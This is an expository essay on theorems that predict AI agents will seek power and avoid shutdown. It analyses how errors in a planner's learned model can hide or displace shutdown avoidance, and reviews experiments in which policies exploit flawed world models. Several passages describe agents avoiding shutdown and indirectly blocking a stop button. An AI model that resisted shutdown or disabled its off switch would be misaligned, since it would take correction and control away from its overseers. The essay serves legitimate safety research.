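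The theorems therefore depend on the environment's layout. POWER and optimality do go together at a fork where two actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common where actions are irreversible.

### Retargetability instead of optimality

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Its introductory example simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and two of them make dying the best. Swapping the utility of dying with that of the cherry or the apple in each of those two assignments gives the other four, all of which make survival best.

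The argument requires only that the agent's choice changes when the utilities of outcomes are swapped. A decision procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, some permutation of its parameters makes it favour the second. Theorem 3.6 shows that if n permutations do this, and they always produce distinct parameter settings, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. In Pac-Man, n is 2, so at least two thirds of the settings that favour one side or the other favour survival.

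Many procedures meet this condition, including any whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, such as always picking the worst outcome. An agent that runs into the ghost regardless of its parameters does not meet it.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so a procedure that could find the highest-reward screen reachable in 1,000 steps would leave under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards are. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can find a sword as well as the first room's key. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword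 makes it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more widely, is probably even more retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli expect the same of sufficiently powerful planners.

Retargetability leads to power-seeking only if the agent chooses actions based on their final outcomes and can find the actions that bring those outcomes about. Suppose the player will die unless its first move is to climb down the ladder. An agent that chose its first move based on a reward attached to the move itself would usually pick one of the other four moves and die. An agent that chose based on final outcomes would usually climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive.

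### Goals compatible with training

Neither theorem describes how training shapes an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, begin with an agent that has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function. The agent's *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

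Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else, but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach from there, so a reward function in the training-compatible set stays in the set when we permute those rewards.

The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a *recurrent* state, one the agent can keep returning to. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 once, and a room where the agent could stay forever gives 0.4 per step. At γ = 0.9, the room is worth 4, so shutdown is better. After the swap, the room is worth 50 and shutdown 0.4. If n recurrent states allow such a swap, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine such states the share is at least 90%.

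A recurrent state counts only if its discounted visits add up to more than 1. If the agent could visit a state every tenth step, starting with the tenth, its discounted visits would total about 0.6 at γ = 0.9 and 9.6 at γ = 0.99. More states therefore count as the agent becomes more farsighted.

This result depends partly on the set-up. In Krakovna and Kramar's set-up, the agent receives a reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' graph it keeps receiving reward in the "off" state. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Without this assumption, an agent that faced only negative rewards would often prefer to shut down.

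The least plausible assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. A randomly picked goal could favour almost any behaviour in a new level of CoinRun, but the actual agent ran to the end of the level, where it had always been rewarded in training. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among those they would like future work to relax. Their result needs only a tendency across goals, so it doesn't have to predict which goal the agent learns. But training could favour goals for which the tendency is weaker or stronger.

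### Where the true dynamics enter

The step that counts reward functions involves no dynamics. The transition function is needed to show that a suitable exchange of rewards exists, and to determine what each policy achieves:

| Ingredient | What it takes from the true transition function | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit distributions | How often each policy visits each state | Optimal values, POWER and Proposition 6.9 |
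| POWER-seeking actions | The probability of each next state, and the POWER of that state | Proposition 6.9 |
| Reachable states | Every state that has a positive probability after an action | The conditions of Proposition 6.9 |
| Long-run outcomes | Where each policy spends its time, and which states it can't leave | Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 |
| Outcome sets | Which outcomes the agent's choices actually bring about | Turner and Tadepalli |
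| Recurrent states | Where the agent can keep returning, that shutdown is certain to work, and that no training state is reachable | Krakovna and Kramar |

Small errors affect some of these ingredients much more than others. Changing a transition probability from 0.5 to 0.45 changes POWER only slightly, but raising one from zero to one in a million adds a state to the reachable set and can turn a terminal state into one that the agent eventually leaves.

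If a planner uses a learned model, every item in the table has two versions, the true one and one calculated from the model. The planner chooses its plan using the calculated version, but the true version determines the plan's outcome.

### Trained policies and explicit planners

Turner has since argued that a capable reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't necessarily produce a policy that tries to maximise reward. In Turner and Tadepalli's summary of the argument, reward changes a network during training and so affects how it generalises, but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems treat human override, applies this caution to the power-seeking theorems and says it is an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. It also points out that Krakovna and Kramar replace one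 idealisation, that the agent is optimal, with another, that it learns a goal compatible with its training.

A planner that searches at decision time is closer to the agent in the theorems. Its search uses the reward function or reward predictor directly, so swapping the rewards for the kitchen and the lounge would send the cup robot to the lounge. Turner and Tadepalli note that exhaustive tree search would implement their reward-maximising agent, but that nobody runs it in practice. The cup robot's search is exhaustive, but it covers only 243 sequences and five minutes.

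Turner's argument applies more strongly to a policy trained inside a world model, as in the Dreamer agents, than to a planner that searches. Reinforcement learning trains the network that chooses the Dreamer agent's actions, and that network may have learned habits that earned reward in the model without any general tendency to maximise it. A planner that searches departs from the theorems mainly because its search is limited and its model is learned.

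### Objections to the argument from power-seeking

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI threatens humanity's survival depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

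Thorstad argues that an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown would help to explain why people couldn't stop it if it already wanted to disempower humanity, but not why it wanted to in the first place. An agent could also seek POWER for a harmless goal, such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues link avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others only by conjecture. This objection succeeds against the conclusion that power-seeking leads to catastrophe. It has little bearing on whether model errors displace or disguise power-seeking, because avoiding shutdown already counts as power-seeking for that question.

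The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds some tendency for agents to preserve their options. Thorstad reports that Gallow denies this gives them a reason to disempower people. Disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to maximize the chance that they stay open.

Thorstad's second objection is that permutations of an agent's values matter only if the agent could easily have had one of those other sets of values. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its actual values, so it shuts down. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think he could easily have had those values the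 other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. His third objection, which uses an imaginary "Dreamland" of harmless states, concerns how easily designers could change the count of permutations.

Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's result provides a more specific reply. Training constrains rewards in the states the agent has visited, which makes some permutations implausible, but it leaves open the rewards of states the agent has never seen. Thorstad would answer that a capable agent with reasonable training carries its values over to new situations, as people do. The disagreement is therefore about how learned goals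 generalise, which none of the theorems model realistically. For a planner with a hand-written reward function, we can avoid the dispute by checking what that function favours. The cup robot's rewards favour the kitchen, so it has a reason to stay switched on, regardless of what the other reward functions in its orbit favour.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad by defending a more general version of the claim. It drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Instead, the agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. Its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, except that the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes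 more than others.

A position in the tree gives the agent a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the second one's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. This result covers survival because an agent that has the option of doing nothing loses no lotteries by surviving.

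Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that these proofs are elementary, but points out that they matter in practice, because an agent that is certain to prefer the more powerful position will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither position offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with equal probability. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, and the other nine split the remaining 75% equally. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first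 position, with an expected utility of 1 against 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, with 0.25 against 0.11. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any utility function. Tarsney expects the result to predict much less in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Even the general version assumes that the agent knows which lotteries each position really offers.

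## The theorems applied to a planner whose model is wrong

A planner with a learned model can only choose among the outcomes that its model predicts, some of which may not exist. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), which presents designs for off switches and similar safeguards, separates two worlds that most descriptions of agents treat as one. The *learning world* is where the agent acts and collects data. The *planning world* is a projection built from the learned model, where the planner looks for the best policy. The agent then follows that policy in the learning world. Holtman notes that such an agent has an optimal policy in the usual sense only if its learned model equals the true dynamics from the start.

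If T is the true transition function and T̂ is the learned one, an exact planner returns a policy with the highest value under T̂, even when T̂ differs from T. That policy is by definition optimal in the MDP whose transition function is T̂. The theorems of Turner and colleagues hold for every finite MDP that meets their conditions, including one that exists only inside a planner. They therefore apply to this planner unchanged, but they describe the options in its model rather than those in the world.

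This step and the calculations below are derived from the definitions, not from experiments. They assume that the planner searches perfectly, observes its state correctly and doesn't update its model as it acts.

Replacing T with T̂ affects Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 more than Proposition 6.9. Proposition 6.9 concerns which action tends to be optimal in a given state. The robot performs that action, so a tendency proved for the model is also a tendency in the robot's behaviour. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 concern where an agent ends up, and for a planner with a wrong model they cover only where it *plans* to end up. A robot could plan to avoid ending up off for most reward functions, as the corollary requires, and still end up off for all of them.

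*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point informally: an instrumental incentive depends on the agent's model, and an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may fail. A small example shows that the effect can be large and can go in either direction.

### A fork with six rooms that don't exist

Suppose a robot faces two doors. The left door leads to a loading bay, where a technician switches off every robot that comes in. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can settle in any one of them for good. Each of the four permanent outcomes, "off" and the three rooms, has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

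A robot with an exact model goes left only if "off" has the highest of the four rewards, which happens 25% of the time. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n+1), so the robot's average reward is 4/5.

Suppose the model also contains six rooms that don't exist, each with a reward drawn in the same way. It then has ten outcomes, each equally likely to be the best, and the planner predicts a return of 10/11. Where the robot goes depends on where the model puts the false rooms. Seven of the ten outcomes are behind the left door if the false rooms are beyond the loading bay, but only one is if they are off the hall.

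| Model | Outcomes behind left door | Outcomes behind right door | Robot goes left and is off | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Six false rooms beyond the bay | 7 | 3 | 70% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Six false rooms off the hall | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The last column takes a little more work. Four times in ten, the best outcome in the model is real, and the robot gets there and receives 10/11 on average. Six times in ten, the best outcome is a false room, so the robot ends up somewhere else. Beyond the bay, it ends up off. Off the hall, suppose that the false doors open into one of the three real rooms and lock behind the robot. Either way, it gets one of the nine rewards that weren't the highest. The ten rewards add up to 5 on average, so the other nine average (5 − 10/11)/9 = 5/11. The robot therefore receives

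0.4 × 10/11 + 0.6 × 5/11 = 7/11

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on uniform rewards, because Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem covers every orbit. In the real building, the three rooms contain three copies of "off", so the theorem predicts shutdown avoidance. It predicts the opposite for a planner whose model has false rooms beyond the bay. In that model, the seven outcomes on the left contain two copies of the three on the right, so at least twice as many reward functions favour walking into the bay as favour going right.

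A weaker search wouldn't change this either. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of tendency for agents that choose an outcome at random, draw a few outcomes and keep the best, or accept any outcome above some threshold. In the example, any rule that treats the ten outcomes alike sends the robot left 70% of the time. A weaker search lowers the robot's return without changing the share of shutdowns.

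### What an onlooker would conclude

In an imagined group of a hundred robots at the fork, each has its own reward function and a twin with the same rewards but an exact model. If the false rooms lie beyond the bay, on average 25 robots and their twins go left because "off" is their best real outcome. Another 30 and their twins go right because a real room is the best of all ten outcomes. The error displaces power-seeking in the remaining 45, which walk into the bay to look for a room that doesn't exist, while their twins go right and stay on.

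Of the 100 robots, 70 submit to the technician, but only 25 do so if an engineer first corrects their model. The other 45 of the 70 were trying to avoid shutdown, and the error in their model hid this. An onlooker who saw the 70 submit might well conclude that robots of this kind don't mind being switched off, and watching their behaviour more closely wouldn't have helped much. Holtman points out that any policy is rational under a reward function that gives 1 for following that policy and 0 for anything else. An onlooker who assumes that the robots' model is correct can therefore always explain the 45 by supposing that they like being off.

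If the false rooms lie off the hall instead, 90 robots go right. For 15 of these, the best real outcome is "off", and their twins go left. The error makes these 15 behave as if they were seeking power. Until somebody corrects the model, they are no easier to switch off than the others, because their planners also calculate that entering the bay would reduce their reward. The other 75 robots would stay on even with an exact model, although 45 of them are heading for a room that doesn't exist.

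In both cases, the model overrates the plan by 3/11 on average, and the robot earns about 0.16 less than its twin. An engineer who compares predicted with actual returns can therefore tell that the model is wrong, but not whether the error is leading robots into the bay or keeping them out of it.

That exact equality depends on the outcomes being permanent. Suppose a robot that fails to find its false room off the hall could still choose the best of the three real rooms. The best room averages three quarters of the top score, so the robot's actual return would rise to 0.4 × 10/11 + 0.6 × ¾ × 10/11, or about 0.77. A robot in the bay can't choose again and still averages 0.64. In a building where most mistakes are reversible but shutdown isn't, errors that lead to shutdown would therefore reduce the average return more than errors that keep the robot on.

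A few false rooms are enough to reverse the robots' usual behaviour. With k false rooms beyond the bay, (1 + k)/(4 + k) of the robots go left, which is half of them when k is two and 57% when k is three. The definitions don't determine which side a real model's errors will be on. A robot's log normally stops when somebody switches it off, so we can't use the data to rule out rooms beyond the bay. But nearly all the states a robot could visit are on the side where it stays on, so the model has more places to be wrong there.

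There is some reason to expect a capable agent's model to contain few false options. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals, an algorithm can recover an approximation of the environment's transition function from the agent's policy alone. The approximation becomes more accurate as the agent's failure rate falls or as the goals require more steps. A robot that reliably carries out long errands in the building can't be badly wrong about many of the building's doors. However, no robot can demonstrate success at an errand that continues after its shutdown, so the result is much less reassuring about the model's predictions beyond the bay.

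### False routes and missing rooms

A model can also be wrong about how to reach states that do exist. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, sort the impossible targets that planners set themselves into two kinds. Some are "states" that don't belong to the environment, such as a game screen with no player on it. Others are real states that the agent can't reach from its current state. In their test game, a player has to find a sword and a shield before fighting a monster, and can't drop either item. Once the player has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword, but a planner may still propose one as its next subgoal.

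Suppose that, instead of the six false rooms, the model at the fork contains a false passage from the loading bay to the three real rooms. A room is the best outcome for 75% of reward functions, and the model now has two routes to one. If the false route is slightly shorter, a planner that discounts future rewards always takes it to reach a room. The 25% of robots that prefer "off" also go left, so every robot ends up off. On average, they predict a return of about 0.8 and receive 0.5.

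Corollary 6.14 still holds in this model, since three quarters of the plans end in a room. The robots' tendency to avoid ending up off is as strong as it would be with an exact model, and this tendency sends them to the technician. Counting options wouldn't have revealed the error, because the model contains the same four outcomes as the building. Analyzing this kind of error also requires no assumption about how a reward function scores places that don't exist.

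The model may also wrongly predict a way out of the "off" state. Corollary 6.14 implies shutdown avoidance only if nothing leads out of it. Suppose the model predicts that a robot that is off has a 1% chance per step of being restarted in the room of its choice. At γ = 0.99, this halves the predicted loss from being switched off. A one-in-a-million chance reduces the loss by only about 0.01%. But for an agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited future, even that tiny chance removes the loss, because a finite wait doesn't change the long-run average. Turner and colleagues proved the shutdown result for this kind of agent, so the strongest theorem is also the most sensitive to small errors about whether shutdown is final.

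Models can also leave out real options. Zhao and colleagues list this as a separate error, in which an agent judges a reachable state to be unreachable and may choose a riskier alternative. If the robot's model lacks two of the three rooms, the planner chooses between "off" and the remaining room, so it selects shutdown 50% of the time, twice as often as with a correct model. Its predicted and actual returns both average 2/3. This isn't model exploitation, since the plan does as well in the building as in the model. The error still reduces power-seeking, and comparing predicted with actual returns wouldn't reveal it.

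### Fixed errors in the reward

Reward errors have a different effect. Suppose the robot again has exact dynamics, but its reward predictor adds 1 to the reward for one of the four outcomes. The robot always chooses that outcome, because true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every robot therefore walks into the bay if the error is on "off", and none does if it is on a room. In both cases the planner predicts an average return of 1.5 and receives 0.5.

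The power-seeking theorems don't apply to this planner because it isn't retargetable, since swapping the true rewards never changes its choice. Although its search procedure is perfectly flexible, it behaves like the Pac-Man player that runs into the ghost whatever its parameters are. Whether the planner avoids shutdown depends only on where the error in its model is.

We could apply the theorems by permuting the *predicted* rewards, with the extra 1 included. The error would then move from outcome to outcome, and three of its four possible positions would favour a room. This result would apply to a large batch of robots with errors in random places, but not to one particular robot, whose error stays where it is when the robot gets a new goal.

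By contrast, a planner whose model includes options that don't exist is still retargetable. A robot heads for a false room only if its reward function values that room highly, and swapping that room's reward with a real room's makes the robot go elsewhere. The theorems still apply to this planner, but they apply to the outcomes in its model, some of which don't exist.

Smaller reward errors fall between the two cases. If the predictor adds b to the reward for "off", with b between 0 and 1, the share of robots that go left is

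b + (1 − b⁴)/4

An error of 0.1 raises the share from 25% to 35%, and an error of 0.46 raises it to 70%, as do six false rooms beyond the bay. An engineer therefore can't determine from the frequency of shutdown which kind of error to look for.

Random errors need not change the overall tendency. If the predictor makes an independent error about each outcome, and all the errors come from the same distribution, "off" still has the highest score 25% of the time, by symmetry. Many individual robots go to the wrong place, but the same proportion get switched off. The tendency shifts only when the model is more reliable about some outcomes than others. Suppose only the estimate for "off" has very large errors. The error is positive half the time, and "off" then has the highest score, so the share of robots switched off approaches 50%. If only the estimates for the three rooms have very large errors,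 "off" has the highest score only when all three errors are negative, and the share approaches 12.5%. The same selection for unfamiliar plans makes the optimizer's curse worse. It can make shutdown more or less common, depending on which outcomes the robot has had the least chance to learn about.

### Power the agent knows how to use

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, and Turner and colleagues admit in an appendix that this can give odd results. For example, the definition implies that you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy would have you buy the winning ticket. They propose a second measure, *suboptimal POWER*, for agents with limited knowledge. To calculate it, they take the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function, work out how much reward that policy would earn in the true environment, and average the results over reward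 functions.

Their example is an agent that explores an unfamiliar environment with an absurdly large number of actions, 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. Half of the actions at the start lead left and half lead right. On the left there are two final outcomes, and half of the actions lead to each. On the right there are three, but two of these can each be reached by only one specific action, and all the others lead to the third. The agent goes through three stages of knowledge:

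| What the agent knows | What it can do | Suboptimal POWER at the start, with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Act at random | 0.50 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | Choose the best of three outcomes | 0.75 |
| Everything | Choose the best of five outcomes | 0.83 |

At the middle stage, the agent can choose between two outcomes on the left side, which is worth 2/3 on average. On the right side, it knows how to reach only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average. The right side has more POWER by the original definition (3/4 against 2/3), but the agent can achieve more on the left. Turner and colleagues conclude that limited agents gain power both by moving to better positions and by learning more about the environment.

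In all three stages the agent may be ignorant, but it never acts on a false prediction, so learning the dynamics only adds to what it can do. False options can be worse than ignorance. By the same measure, the robot at the fork has a suboptimal POWER of 0.8 with the exact planner and 0.64 with the planner that has six false rooms. With k false rooms on either side, the figure is (8 + k)/(10 + 2k). A hundred false rooms lower it to 0.51, barely more than the 0.5 the robot would get by choosing a real outcome at random.

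Meanwhile, the robot's power according to its own model rises from 0.8 with an exact model to 0.91 with six false rooms and 0.99 with a hundred. Even a robot designed to seek POWER for its own sake would choose wrongly at the fork. With six false rooms beyond the bay, its model gives the left side a POWER of 7/8 and the right side 3/4. The left side's true POWER is 1/2, so the robot would go left and lose nearly all its options.

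### Dreamland

Thorstad raises a closely related objection to the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad takes the small graph in which an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or the right. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, at every discount factor. The designers can make each state there stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

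Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two replies and finds fault with both. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger simply by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all of Dreamland's states are much the same and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because if a thousand kinds of sheep-counting amount to a single option, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show much.

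The fork example illustrates this dilemma. If "off" is replaced with a Dreamland of seven states, all with independent rewards, the robot goes left 70% of the time, and with 27 states it goes left 90% of the time. If the reward function gives all the Dreamland states the same random reward, they count as a single outcome and the share returns to 25%, however many there are. If every Dreamland state has a reward of 0, the robot never enters. Equal rewards can also make shutdown more likely. In the original fork, a robot that values the three real rooms equally has only two different rewards to choose between, so it accepts shutdown half the time. The share therefore depends on how many outcomes the reward function distinguishes, which is at most the number of states.

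A model with false rooms beyond the bay is in effect an accidental Dreamland. The robot enters for options that it could never use, and the 70% in the table is the same as for Dreamland. Only the return differs. The robot receives 7/11 instead of the 10/11 that it predicted and would have received in a real Dreamland.

For a planner with a learned reward predictor, this reading weakens the reply that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick. The agent could do so only if its predictor gave similar scores to similar states. The predictor has no training data about rooms that don't exist, so its scores for them may differ widely even when the rooms are similar. A hand-written reward function that counts cups would be less vulnerable to this error, unless the model also fills the false rooms with different numbers of cups.

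It also makes the first reply more practical, since a designer could try to put Dreamland into the model without building it. Holtman develops a neater version of this idea, in which the designer instead removes the effect of the agent's stop button from the model. The button works in the learning world, but in the planning world pressing it doesn't change what the agent can do next. The planner may predict that somebody will press the button soon, but it has no direct reason to prevent this, because in the planning world it would lose nothing. Unlike Dreamland, this approach doesn't depend on how the agent values imaginary states.

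Holtman acknowledges that risks remain. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips and its best plan is to threaten people until they help. A model that predicts people's reactions correctly will also predict that threats work better once the agent has blocked access to the button, which gives the agent an *indirect* reason to block it. Errors in the learned part of the model may also mean that the best action in the planning world damages the button in the learning world as a side effect. This second case would look to an onlooker like a machine disabling its own off switch, but by the definitions used here it would be imitation, because correcting the model would remove the behaviour. Holtman adds that no known technique reduces such risks to zero.

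### Which MDP the theorems concern

Dreamland raises the question of who decides how many states there are, a version of which critics had already put to Turner. Suppose an agent can go down to a single final state or right to several. If we counted the single state as a million states that look the same to us, most reward functions would favour going down, and the theorems would seem to depend on how somebody drew the diagram. Another critic imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the contents of the blog are part of the state, no two histories lead to the same state. The diagram then becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER.

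In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that the agent's interface and its environment together determine the MDP, so nobody can draw the diagram at will. The interface is the designers' encoding of what the agent observes and can do, for example as game screens and button presses. The environment then determines which screen follows which button press. The claim that the ghost in Pac-Man "really" stands for five googolplex different game-over states is a factual claim about this encoding, and it is false. It also implies that someone could write reward functions that distinguish all those states. Turner concedes that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once, because dying would give them so many outcomes to choose from.

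This is a good answer for an agent that optimises against its real environment. But a planner with a learned model also depends on that model, which the interface and the environment don't determine. Two robots with the same cameras and motors in the same building can have different models because they learned from different logs. Each robot therefore has two MDPs, the environment's and its model's. Both are matters of fact, but the robot chooses its actions using the model's.

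The interface also allows many false options. A camera can encode far more images than the building will ever produce. All of them are in the state space, and a reward predictor that takes images as input will score each one. In the true MDP, the images the building never produces don't affect planning because no action leads to them. A learned transition function may well predict that some actions do, so a planner can end up pursuing a game screen with no player on it.

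The case Turner concedes could therefore arise in a learned model. Pac-Man does not have five googolplex game-over states, but once the ghost catches the player, a network that predicts the next screen might produce a great variety of made-up screens with different predicted rewards. If so, a planner that used this network would tend to run into the ghost, for the reason Turner gives.

Many latent models carry a memory of earlier observations, so two routes to the same room can end in different latent states. If we drew an independent reward for every latent state, the tendency to avoid shutdown could disappear, as it does with the blog. The tendency returns if the reward predictor ignores the memory and responds only to the room because, as in Dreamland, what matters is which states the reward function distinguishes.

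For a planner, Turner's argument therefore depends on what the planner's model predicts after each action, especially after shutdown. If the model is a small table of transitions, an engineer can read these predictions from it. A large network can predict too many outcomes to list, but an engineer can start it in the "off" state, run it forward many times with different actions, and check whether it ever predicts anything other than "off".

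## Experiments with errors in learned dynamics

We need experiments because we can't tell from the definitions alone whether a real model's errors lead an agent towards shutdown or away from it. Researchers rarely give simulated agents an off switch, so the closest these experiments come to shutdown is an episode that ends early. In many standard tasks, this happens when the agent dies, falls over or touches a hazard, and it can't achieve anything after that.

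### The Doom agent

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The agent earned a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute.

Two neural networks learned from 10,000 recorded games played by an agent that moved at random. One compressed each screen into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm trained it entirely inside this learned model, favouring the versions that survived longest.

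In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some games. In others, a fireball started to form and the agent's movements put it out. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller received the network's internal memory as an input, as if a player could see the game engine's variables.

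Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. The network offers several possible continuations of the game and draws one at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
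| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature survived for nearly the full minute in the model but only about five and a half seconds in the game, no better than random moves. At that temperature, the model almost never samples a continuation in which a monster fires, so nearly any policy survives and training barely favors better ones. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was slightly harder than the game, and exploiting the model's errors no longer worked reliably. The controller trained at that temperature lasted about 31 seconds in the game.

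The exploit helped the agent survive only in the model. In the game it led to an early death, as false rooms beyond the loading bay would. But this task rewarded the agent for surviving, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an agent with some other goal would have died in the same way.

### A walking robot whose model left out falling

Two remedies soon became standard. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found that policies tend to exploit regions where the model has too little data. They trained the policy on an *ensemble* of separately fitted models, so that an exploit had to work in several models to be rewarded. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, kept simulated runs short, an approach Janner later recommended, so that the policy had little time to reach states where the model was badly wrong.

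Neither remedy helps much if the log omits an entire kind of event. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained walking policies inside it. The model predicts 45 body measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, fifty times a second. The available data covered 200 seconds of walking without a fall. Each reinforcement learning update used two seconds of simulation for each of 4,096 robots. Singh then tested the finished policies in a separate physics simulator.

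Policies trained in three of the rebuilt models had predicted returns of 3.8, 4.0 and 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the original developers' model. In the physics simulator, the policy with the lowest predicted return fell in 10% of episodes, while the other three fell in every episode.

Inside the rebuilt models, at most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall. When Singh gave these models the true lead-up to a fall, they predicted it in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as a competent policy did. The models predicted more walking in situations where the robot actually fell. This is the same kind of error as the false rooms beyond the loading bay, and it led the robot to fall, which was the only outcome that ended the episode.

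An ensemble didn't solve the problem. Singh rebuilt the model with five prediction heads on a shared network, trained them on the same log, which contained no falls, and subtracted their disagreement from the reward. One of the two resulting policies stood still, and the other fell in every episode. Singh also found that, in general, such disagreement ranked the model's errors well but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated model.

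The same penalty backfired in a different way when Singh trained a model on 6 million transitions from the physics simulator. Over 2,000 updates, the simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. The penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the best policy was to end the episode at once. Krakovna and Kramar excluded negative rewards from their theorem because agents that receive them often prefer to shut down. Here, a safeguard against model error made the rewards negative. This is a case of displacement, because a twin with an exact model would have had no disagreement to penalise and so no reason to stop. It may not be typical, because Singh traces part of the failure to two mistakes in training the model.

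Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either. Singh fine-tuned the original developers' model on data from the physics simulator, producing 18 slightly different copies. All 18 predicted the robot's movements one and eight steps ahead better than the original, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Lambert and colleagues had to search for a model that was accurate but bad for control, whereas Singh got such models from ordinary fine-tuning. A better check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each model and see how well it tracked its commands, but a team building its first model may not have such a policy.

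### Policies trained in video models

Many recent world models predict video. Engineers use them to improve *vision-language-action* policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The policy acts inside the predicted video, a classifier predicts from the frames whether the task succeeded, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy.
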